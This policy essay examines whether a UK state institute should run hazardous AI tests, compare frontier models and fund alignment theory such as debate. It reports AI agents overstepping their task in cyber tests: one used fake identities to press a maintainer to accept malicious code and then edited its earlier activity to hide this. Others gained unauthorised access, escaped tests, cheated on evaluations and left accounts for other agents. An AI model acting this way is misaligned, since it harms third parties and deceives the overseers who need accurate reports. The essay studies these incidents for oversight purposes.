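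These studies are useful, but a good university laboratory could probably have done either. The work for which AISI most needs its defence partners presumably remains secret. A sceptic could therefore accept that the state has an edge in biological testing and still say there is little public evidence that AISI has used it well. The secrecy also makes a count of AISI's publications a poor measure of its work.

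Reviewers with security clearance could fix part of the problem. Five of them working two weeks a year each would take only ten weeks of expert time annually. AISI would have to choose people from outside the teams and agencies that designed the tests, which is hard because few people have both the clearance and the knowledge. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can already see secret material, but its members are politicians and would need scientists to advise them. Joint tests with the American institute offer another check, though the two governments share intelligence and may both rely on the same mistaken information.

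AISI could also delay publication. This suits cyber research, because the details of a software flaw are much less dangerous once most people have installed the fix. Delay would do little for biology research, where no such fix exists and a dangerous method may be just as dangerous in ten years. For that work, AISI could publish how well its tests perform without publishing the questions. For example, it could have two groups of experts mark the same answers separately and report how often they agree. Poor agreement would suggest that the scores mean little.

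RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, has set out the security risks of giving outsiders different kinds of access to frontier models, and controls to reduce them. The government could do the same for access to its own secret research, because the present choice between publishing a study and keeping it secret seems cruder than it needs to be.

### The incident of July 2026

Hazardous tests need careful handling as well as secret knowledge, and AISI's handling failed in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been asking AI agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. It had deliberately given the agents access to the real internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block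 hacking. In ten of the 122 runs, which used seven models, an agent acted against real people or organisations.

In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. It created false online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. But AISI admitted that several cases came close to causing harm, and that alert people, rather than any technical barrier, had prevented it.

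The ten runs consisted of nine of the 43 that used Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The 21% is therefore a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere.

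Some of the causes were AISI's own. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led to the agent treating the challenge as unsolvable unless it went beyond its task, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes, from the technical report, that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk with weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough as the models improved. It also had no system for monitoring these tests as they ran, and it took about three days to notice the unsanctioned activity, which began on 25 July.

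AISI's own research should have made it more suspicious. In April it had published an experiment in which an agent inside a supposedly closed environment worked out that AISI was running it and inferred who one of the operators was. On 21 July, four days before the trouble began, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. The NCSC had been a partner for more than a year by then, but access to expert cyber defenders evidently does not help much if nobody asks them to examine the test.

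AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of noticing the problem. It also paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and it published its account on 4 August. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute was able to resume most testing around the end of September, after several teams had worked on security with the NCSC's support. The teams tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and changed how AISI designs tests and the environments they run in. Staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

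Two months is a long pause in this field. By February, AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling roughly every five months, and at that pace it grows by about a third in two months. If a country relies on one body for its most dangerous tests, an accident there can leave the government without new results when it needs them.

### Whether a state should run hazardous tests

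Private testers had similar trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems during tests built by an outside partner. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them connected. One case occurred in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Irregular also traced most of the problems it discovered to its controls on internet access. That July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of one of the company's own tests to attack Hugging Face.

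On this evidence, AISI looks neither much better nor much worse than the others. It found its problem sooner than Anthropic found the January case, but it had connected its models to the internet on purpose, while Anthropic's partner did so by mistake. AISI had a reason, since real attackers use the internet and a test without it can be unrealistic, but that doesn't explain the lack of monitoring.

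AISI did at least learn something from the episode that others can use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The researchers therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. AISI (2026) draws the more practical lesson that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

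A state body has one disadvantage that a company doesn't. If the malicious code had spread abroad, the British government would have had to explain to other countries why its computers had attacked their citizens. Those countries might have doubted the explanation, because criminals and hostile states often give similar ones and few people believe them.

AISI also investigated itself and decided when it was safe to start again. It sensibly planned an independent review by METR, but it was helping to decide what the review would cover. British laboratories that handle dangerous germs answer to the Health and Safety Executive, a separate regulator that can stop unsafe work. AISI's most dangerous tests should probably have a similar check. The NCSC has the technical knowledge to provide one, although it would be judging security measures it had helped to design.

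The Cabinet Office announced in October that the government would look at how to identify and report near misses involving AI, and that the NCSC and AISI were working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. AISI's experience makes it useful for this work. Any duty to report near misses should also apply to AISI's own tests, because the July incident was the kind of event it would be meant to catch.

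## Whether comparing models across companies needs a state

The July incident happened to provide a comparison between two companies' models. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 went wrong far more often than those running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI sells no models, so its comparisons would be more credible than either company's. But METR and the universities don't sell frontier models either, so the state needs another advantage over them, such as better access or more freedom to publish.

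### What a fair comparison requires

The July runs were a poor comparison because some of them influenced others. In a fair comparison, every model does the same tasks under the same conditions. The tasks should preferably be private, because a developer that has seen a test can train its model to pass it.

Testers also have to put equal effort into drawing out what each model can do. Suppose a tester gives two models the same 100 hacking tasks twice, first after spending a day adapting the prompts and tools to each model, and then after spending two weeks.

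| | Score after one day's work | Score after two weeks' work |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 62% |
| Model B | 44% | 55% |

Model A scores higher than Model B at both levels of effort. But if B's developer shares its model early and A's shares it late, the tester may have two weeks for B and only a day for A. B would then score 55% and A 50%, and ministers would be told that the weaker model was the more dangerous one.

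Gains of this size are realistic. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that two weeks of concentrated work on the tools and instructions around one model raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points.

The computing budget can matter even more. Models process text in units called tokens, and testers usually cap how many a model may use. The Decoder describes a study by Lyptus Research in which OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could manage hacking tasks that take a person about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus found that the length of task models could manage had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the bigger budget made as much difference as about ten months of progress, so a careless choice of budget could easily outweigh a real difference between two companies' models.

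Access has to be comparable too. If one company supplies a version without safeguards and another supplies only its public version, the second model will refuse some tasks it could do and look less capable than it is. AISI says that it sometimes receives models with different safeguards from the public version, and often can't train them further to see what they might do.

Finally, the tester has to be free to name the models when it publishes the results, because a hospital can't use anonymized results to choose between them.

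### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI released the Trends Report on 18 December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Until then, AISI had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report covered more than 30 models, mainly language models released between 2022 and October 2025.

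AISI found rapid improvement in every field it tested. In late 2023, the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, but by mid-2025 they did so more than 40% of the time. On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI also asked people without scientific training to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a workable one were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI as for those who had only the internet.

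The differences between companies were clearest in the tests of safeguards. AISI found a way around the defences of every system it tested, but one took an expert 10 minutes and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. AISI attributed the variation mostly to how much work companies had done on their defences and which systems they had chosen to protect. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. Age did not fully explain the variation either, because some very recent systems were still vulnerable to basic tricks that were already widely available.

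AISI did not name any model or company, and wrote that it wanted to illustrate trends and not "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". People want a neutral state body to make this kind of comparison, but without the names, a customer such as a bank choosing a chatbot cannot use the results to pick one.

AISI may have had good reasons not to name the models. Naming the easiest system to attack would help criminals as well as banks, and a company that came out badly might stop sharing its models. AISI gave neither reason, and it has named models at other times, as when it tested Mythos. Academics who work with publicly sold models depend less on the companies' cooperation. The Yale team that studied persuasion ranked models from four companies and named them all.

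### The gap between open and closed models

AISI named the models in its July 2026 comparison of hacking ability, which put recent open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. The gap had previously been six to ten months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains the method.

The better evidence came from 70 short tasks. A data analyst who knew little about security could do the easiest, while the hardest usually needed someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

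AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, including the 32-step attack it had used to test Mythos. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model that was seven months older. AISI trusts these results less because it has only a few such networks. It also says it did not tune its setup to the open models, so they are probably slightly more capable than they looked.

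The models used equal numbers of tokens, but at very different prices. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 71 runs with DeepSeek. If extra attempts help, the performance gap between the models might be smaller for a criminal on a fixed budget than it was in AISI's tests.

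In October, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, estimated in *Open-weight models* that open models trailed closed ones in cyber ability by six to seven months. That fits both AISI's new range and its old one of six to ten months, so it doesn't confirm that the gap had narrowed. The gap may also have widened again after July. AISI had warned that its result might not last, because two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large jumps in April. In general ability, Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at only four months.

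Other organisations without government backing got similar results. Lyptus estimated a lag of 5.7 months in cyber ability. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind named models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cyber and biology tasks. It also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In the Trends Report, AISI itself had used figures from METR and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis for the general gap.

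AISI doesn't seem to have needed to be a state body to make this comparison. Anyone can download the open models, and Anthropic was already selling the closed ones that AISI compared them with. AISI did need its unpublished results from 2025 to say that the gap was narrowing, and it had simulated networks that are expensive to build. It also published about three months before Epoch. But a nonprofit with enough money and an early start could have had the same advantages.

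The second estimate was still useful. The measurements depend heavily on the choice of tasks and budgets, so similar results from two organisations using separate methods are more convincing than either result alone. This supports having several testers, and AISI can reasonably be one of them.

### What METR has seen inside the developers

METR poses a harder problem for supporters of a state tester, because it has also obtained information that companies do not publish. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR both the unredacted draft of its report and the version it meant to publish. METR thought the process was close to the outside scrutiny it wanted, but warned that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

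In early 2026, Anthropic again shared an unredacted report, now on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) commented on both the redactions and the argument. METR then reviewed what Anthropic had written in February about the risks of automating AI research, and this time METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the risk. METR, a nonprofit, published this criticism even though it depends on Anthropic for access and computing credits.

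METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's case rested substantially on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and the full survey results, which METR saw but its readers could not. METR tried to mark where this material had influenced its conclusions, but it did not judge whether Anthropic was right to keep the material private.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. But METR also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. It could at least tell the public that these examples made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

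The redactions were more damaging the following month, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. When AISI's directors wrote to Burnham about the same trend later that month, they used a figure Anthropic had reported itself. The directors may have seen more than they could write down, but judging by the public record, METR had a better view of the trend than they did.

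Rival companies seem willing to give METR access for some purposes. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR pilot, lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI as participants. The pilot assessed the risks from AI agents that each company used internally. METR has also investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved and reasoned during the attack on Hugging Face.

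It is much less certain that all four would hand over data on the speed of their research. Anthropic's worry about helping its competitors would apply even more strongly to a table comparing several companies' figures. The companies probably also measure their progress in different ways, so METR would have to persuade them to run the same internal tests. A voluntary comparison also leaves out any company that declines, and a company with something to hide would have the strongest reason to decline. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer took part in the pilot.

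A government could get around this by making disclosure compulsory, as several proposals for legal powers would. Until it does, AISI has to ask for access just as METR does.

### The terms of AISI's access

In August 2026, Narayan told Reuters that AISI's voluntary agreements with developers gave it early access to almost every frontier model, as the journalist Paul Sandle reported. Microsoft had signed an agreement in May, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

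The agreement with Google DeepMind shows how loose such terms can be. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company agreed to give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models and to share information about AI progress and new security risks. The memorandum lasts for 36 months, until about December 2028, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. It doesn't define priority access or mention how early AISI will get a model, whether the safeguards will be off, or whether AISI may publish what it finds. The memorandum leaves any existing agreements between the two in place, and those may cover these points.

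The same deal made AISI and Google DeepMind research partners. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) promised to share models, data and ideas for joint work on topics such as monitoring the reasoning that models write before they answer. When Fortune (2025) asked whether AISI could stay objective about its partner's models, William Isaac of Google DeepMind did not answer directly, but said the research was separate from the company's other dealings with AISI and no money would change hands.

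The research is probably less of a worry than the rest of the memorandum, which covers a possible "Gemini for Government" offer to British departments and a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. AISI has no model to sell, but it is part of a government that may be buying one. The memorandum rules out any advantage for Google in future contracts, which helps. But if AISI ranked Gemini above its rivals, a losing company could easily complain that the government's dealings with Google had influenced the ranking. A ranking from Yale would be less open to that complaint.

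Anthropic's arrangement seems to have given government researchers deeper access. By September 2025 the company had shared models at several stages of development, unreleased versions, and internal security information with them, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. CyberScoop reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic shared models, classifiers and training data with British and American government researchers. The training data were presumably for the classifiers, since AISI's staff still learn nothing about how companies train their leading models.

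Uneven access of this kind distorts comparisons and penalises the more open company. If one developer lets AISI examine five early versions of a model over three months, while another hands over a finished model two weeks before release, AISI will probably find more problems in the first developer's model, even if the second's is more dangerous. A company that expected AISI to publish a ranking would have a reason to share less. That may be the best argument for keeping names out of reports like the one in December 2025, at least until every developer gives AISI the same access.

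### The interruption of September and October 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received it. Anthropic did not explain why. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI therefore could not compare OpenAI's newest model with that of its main rival.

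On 24 September, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported a wider restriction in Politico, writing that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and justified the policy partly by saying "they're American companies".

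This was in keeping with an executive order from earlier in the summer. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the order set up a voluntary preview of certain models for the US government, ahead of any other trusted partner.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. AISI would again have early access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after Narayan had lobbied privately for this (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). Reuters asked Trump's representatives and the two American companies for comment but got no immediate reply (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

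Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days for the interruption is the time between the two newspaper stories. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days by the second story, so the interruption probably lasted longer for AISI. But it did less harm than it might have, because much of it overlapped with AISI's own pause in its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy think tank, called it "unserious" to rely on AISI for more than another two years, since Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Even a British law might not have helped in this case. Parliament could make a company submit a model before selling it in Britain, but Anthropic had said Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain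 American organisations.

METR is American, and in October it was studying Anthropic's internal data while AISI was waiting for the White House to relent. AISI had difficulty because it was foreign, and a British university might have done no better. But Washington is more likely to see a rival interest in another government's laboratory than in a nonprofit, so being a government body probably made AISI's position worse.

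Being part of the state doesn't guarantee the freedom to publish either. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House told the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop releasing public reports on its tests of advanced models. Gizmodo reported only that the center's ability to share its findings was in question. A British Prime Minister could presumably give AISI the same instruction. No minister can give it to METR, though companies can redact what METR sees.

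Nonprofits and universities can therefore handle most comparisons of models already on sale. AISI has more to offer on unreleased models, especially for tests that use secret information, but it would need the same terms from every developer. It could ask each for a fixed number of weeks with a new model, a version without safeguards, and the right to publish named results once the model is out and the company has had time to fix any weaknesses. Some developers might refuse, but AISI could publish a list of those that agreed.

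## Whether a state body can sustain long-term research free of pressure

Much of alignment theory needs no access to unreleased models, so neither a developer nor the White House can easily stop it. The work is also slow, which supporters of a state laboratory say suits AISI. Because it has no product to ship, AISI can spend years on a question that may take a long time to produce results or may never make a company money.

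A government institute has no shareholders, but it still answers to ministers, and a change of government might end a long project even if a bad financial quarter would not. AISI's own alignment research is a good test of whether a state body can sustain long-term research.

### How debate is supposed to work

Suppose an AI system tells its developer that a new piece of software is safe, and the software is too complicated for any person to check. Debate, which Irving and two colleagues proposed at OpenAI in 2018, is a way of training the system to answer honestly anyway:

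1. One model gives an answer and its reasons.
2. A second model, about as capable, points to the step it thinks is wrong.
3. The first model defends that step by breaking it into smaller ones. The second objects to one of those, and they continue until they disagree about something simple.
4. A judge, who can be a person or a weaker AI, decides that one point, and the training rewards the winner.

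The hope is that an honest opponent needs to refute only one step of a liar's argument, so the judge could reward the truth without being able to follow all of it.

At OpenAI, Beth Barnes found a serious problem with the debate method by having people play the debaters and argue about physics problems before a judge who had not seen the problems. She fixed several flaws in the rules but got stuck on one, as Irving described in an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one would reply that a real mistake should be easy to point out.

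If one step in a 100-step argument is wrong, an honest debater who can only guess has a 1% chance of pointing the judge to it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving, by then at AISI, and two researchers at Google DeepMind proposed different rules. The debater opposing the argument estimates how likely each step is to be true, instead of having to find the wrong one. If each of the 100 steps seems 99% likely, and mistakes are independent, the whole argument is only about 37% likely to hold.

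Small errors in these estimates matter a great deal, though. If each step were 99.9% likely to be correct, the same argument would be about 90% likely to hold. The researchers proved that an honest debater can win under their rules without much more computing power than its opponent, but the proof assumes that the conclusion does not depend on such small differences, and in some real arguments it surely does.

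AISI's alignment team also worked out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl and three AISI colleagues, considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The developer would need evidence for four claims: that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that the company can tolerate a few mistakes.

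### Why a developer might neglect it

Debate is still a long way from being useful in practice. Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody has a good solution to the problem Barnes found, and that today's models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of argument. Even perfect debate rules would be useless if ordinary training never led models to the honest strategy. If the method did work, a developer would still have to adopt it, which might be expensive. Irving thinks companies could accept safer training methods that were two to ten times slower during a temporary pause in AI development, but would find it hard to do so in a race.

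He says the companies do hardly any theory. Their researchers have learned from decades of machine learning that experiments work, but the problems that worry him may not show up in experiments until models are much more capable than people, so a company that waits for evidence of them could get it too late.

Irving is now raising money for an organisation that does theory, so he has an interest in saying that others neglect it. The history of debate also reflects better on the companies than he suggests. OpenAI employed the people who proposed it and paid for Barnes's experiments, and Google DeepMind employed two of the three people who wrote the 2025 paper. Companies evidently do start long-term research of this kind. They may be less good at continuing it when they need the same people for a product, but AISI has also had trouble keeping its staff.

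### What became of the alignment team

Irving's new nonprofit is called Resolution. Two other founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, also came from AISI's alignment team, and more of the team's researchers were to follow. The remaining founders came from Timaeus, a research group that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

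Irving left for family reasons, so his departure is weak evidence that government is a bad place for theory. In their announcement, the founders mainly explain why they did not join a developer. They repeat Irving's complaint about the companies' narrow range of strategies, and argue that if they find only obstacles to alignment, they can speak out more forcefully from outside the companies. An official may also find it hard to speak out forcefully, although AISI's directors did so when they wrote to Burnham.

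The AI Security Institute (AISI) still does alignment work. In August 2026 it was still offering Alignment Project grantees help from its alignment team. One of its researchers, David Africa, found that training a model to be consistent can accidentally make its written reasoning harder to follow. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

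This is useful research, but it deals with models that already exist. In October, the AI Security Institute (AISI) jobs page listed one job under the alignment team, leading work on the risks of AI agents and how to reduce them. One listing is weak evidence, and AISI may still have theorists or hire more. But the best-known people working on debate there have left, and the alignment work it has published since is mostly experimental.

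Asked what he could do at AISI that he couldn't do at OpenAI or DeepMind, Irving named closeness to national security, to policy and to other governments, but did not mention freedom to do long-term research. He said foreign governments paid more attention to a package of research from AISI, METR and others when AISI presented it than they would have if the nonprofits had come alone.

### Staff, leaders and money

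A long project needs some of its original members to stay until the end. A team of eight that lost a quarter of its people every year would have about two of those members left after five years. New people can take over, but in theoretical work much of the progress is unwritten knowledge held by those who tried the ideas that failed.

AISI's pay limit and the "tour of duty" attitude of some staff both suggest high turnover. Some contracts are also short. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of testing on a 24-month temporary appointment. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that it agreed a special hiring process with AISI in 2024, judged the pilot a success and extended the approach to other organisations. But Irving says AISI finds it much easier to hire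 talented junior researchers than senior ones, and a ten-year research programme needs senior people to choose its direction.

AISI's leadership has changed quickly. Ollie Ilott, a former director, had moved to a senior post in DSIT by August 2025 (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). His successor, Beaumont, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that he had joined only a few months earlier. By May 2026 The Star called Beaumont the interim director, and by November de Zoete and Burnikell held the job.

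Some departures still benefit the government. Ilott now leads the AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Leung advises the same taskforce and became AISI's vice-chair in September. Having people close to the Prime Minister who know AISI's work well helps its findings reach him, but it is less helpful to a researcher who has had to explain a five-year project to several directors.

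AISI's funding has been steadier than its leadership. The Star put the government's total backing at £360 million, about five and a half years of funding at £66 million a year, though AISI has already spent some of it. The government can also make longer commitments, such as the four-year, £38.6 billion settlement recorded in DSIT's annual report for UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research. A similar commitment to AISI's alignment team would cost very little by comparison.

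### Changes of name and remit

The government renamed AISI in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told MPs that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI gained a team on criminal misuse and a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The government also said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech.

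Some people thought the change went beyond the name. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to the use of AI by the military and security services. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* pointed out that Britain had declined that week to sign an international declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI. Sims reported in Security Matters that AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the institute had focused on security from the start. His account is only partly right, since DSIT's founding paper included both safety and security in the institute's scope.

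Alignment research continued after the change. The research agenda that AISI published that May still covered AI systems that escape human control, and AISI launched the Alignment Project in July. Britain has had three Prime Ministers from two parties since AISI began, and AISI grew under all of them, a stability that a start-up may not offer its researchers.

AISI was lucky that it could present alignment as a security problem. Research on whether AI treats some groups unfairly would have been harder to present that way. A minister can redirect research without banning anything, because staff who want funding next year learn which words to use and which projects not to propose. DSIT's own priorities lasted only from April to December 2025, when a new secretary of state changed them.

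The American institute has had a harder time. When it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, it kept its tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and guarding against foreign rules that might burden American technology. That last task gives it a commercial interest to protect, even though it sells nothing. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, leaving it without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). These changes would have made it an unwise choice for a theorist with a five-year research plan.

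### AI agents that do alignment research

Meanwhile, the developers' models are changing how alignment research can be done. According to the founders of Resolution, coding agents have improved so quickly since late 2025 that AI can now run experiments for researchers. Frontier models have also begun to do original mathematics and recently disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős.

This weakens the case for state research on problems where progress is easy to score. An agent can propose a fix, train a small model, measure the result and repeat the process all night. At the staff cost estimated earlier, £1 million pays for about five researcher-years at AISI. If an automated experiment cost £50, which is a guess, the same money would pay for 20,000 experiments. AISI could buy access to such agents too, but it would have little reason to compete with developers on problems they already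 want to solve.

Other problems have no good score. Agents trying to reduce deception will reduce whatever their test detects, so a model that deceives people in ways the test misses may appear fixed. Barnes's experiments showed how this can happen, because her judges could not see the flaw in the winning argument. Somebody has to decide what to measure and check whether a fix still works outside the test. An independent body is well suited to that, since a developer that has spent heavily on a fix has an incentive not to find out that it failed.

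Resolution expects theory to be easier to automate than experiments in some ways, because computers can check a proof. But a correct proof about a simplified model may have no bearing on a real AI system. Resolution's founders think that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models are much worse at this kind of judgement than the best human researchers. The founders are not confident that automation will work in time.

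If automation works, however, patience may matter less than money. Resolution wants to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, mostly because AI agents use so much computing power. That is roughly £75 million to £113 million, more than AISI's total annual spending. A state laboratory that protected five theorists from commercial pressure but could not pay for their agents might still fall behind.

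The value of protecting long-term research also depends on how soon AI far more capable than people arrives. Irving thinks two to three years is most likely, though he accepts that it could take ten. If he is right about the shorter estimate, research that needs a decade will be too late, and AISI's theorists need protection only until about 2029. The turnover of the past two years looks much more worrying if it takes ten.

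### Universities and nonprofits

No kind of organisation offers long horizons, plenty of computing power and independence together.

| | How long work can continue | Computing power | Who can apply pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Decades for a professor with tenure, but grants are often short | Usually modest | Grant funders |
| Nonprofit | As long as donors pay | Whatever donors will buy | Donors, and developers that provide access |
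| AISI | As long as ministers support it and staff stay | Priority use of public supercomputers | Ministers |
| Developer | Until a product needs the staff or computers | By far the most | Investors and competitors |

Universities have traditionally been the home of long-term research, and a mathematician with tenure has more freedom than anyone at AISI. But Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, gave up tenure to work on alignment at Timaeus, which suggests that freedom was not enough for him. University theorists can also find it hard to test their ideas on large models. Universities are not completely secure either, since DSIT lists the unplanned closure of a research-intensive university among its main risks.

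A public body isn't necessarily independent of companies either. Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic after joining AISI, which must have cost him a lot of money, given how much the company's value has risen since. But Matt Clifford planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, the public research agency, after taking a lobbying job at Anthropic. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this a clear conflict of interest.

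A well-funded nonprofit now seems better placed than AISI to work on theory like debate. It can pay more, raise money from several donors and keep its researchers on one problem whoever is in government. AISI would still need a few people who understand the theory, to advise ministers and to suggest research problems for others to work on. AISI should also be better placed than most nonprofits to handle models that developers will share only with very secure organisations, although the White House request showed that this can fail.

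The government could help AISI pursue long-term research by giving it some distance from ministers, as it once planned to do. Soon after the 2024 election, Kyle told technology executives that a bill would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which the government funds but does not run day to day, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. When an MP asked in July 2025 about giving AISI statutory powers, the minister made no commitment, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*. A year later, the government moved AISI closer to the Prime Minister.

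That move probably helped AISI's warning reach Burnham, and an arm's-length body might have had to wait longer for his attention. But research on debate doesn't need to reach the Prime Minister within days. The government could keep the testers in the Cabinet Office, give the long-term researchers a separate five-year budget, and have outside scientists rather than ministers review their work.

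## Whether good testing depends on doing research

AISI's experience suggests that a tester of frontier models who did no research would soon start getting wrong answers, although it doesn't show that AISI needs all the research it does. Frontier models change every few months, and some behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Testing in many other fields needs no research. A hospital laboratory can measure cholesterol without studying it, because cholesterol stays the same from year to year and other people worked out the method long ago. If frontier models could be tested the same way, separating the testers from the long-term researchers would do little harm.

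### Getting a model to show what it can do

A model's score depends partly on how much work the tester puts into getting it to perform well. Research summarised in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* found that better prompts, tools and other elicitation methods could improve performance as much as training a model with five to twenty times more computing power. If a tester skips this work, the model may score only as well as an older, weaker one.

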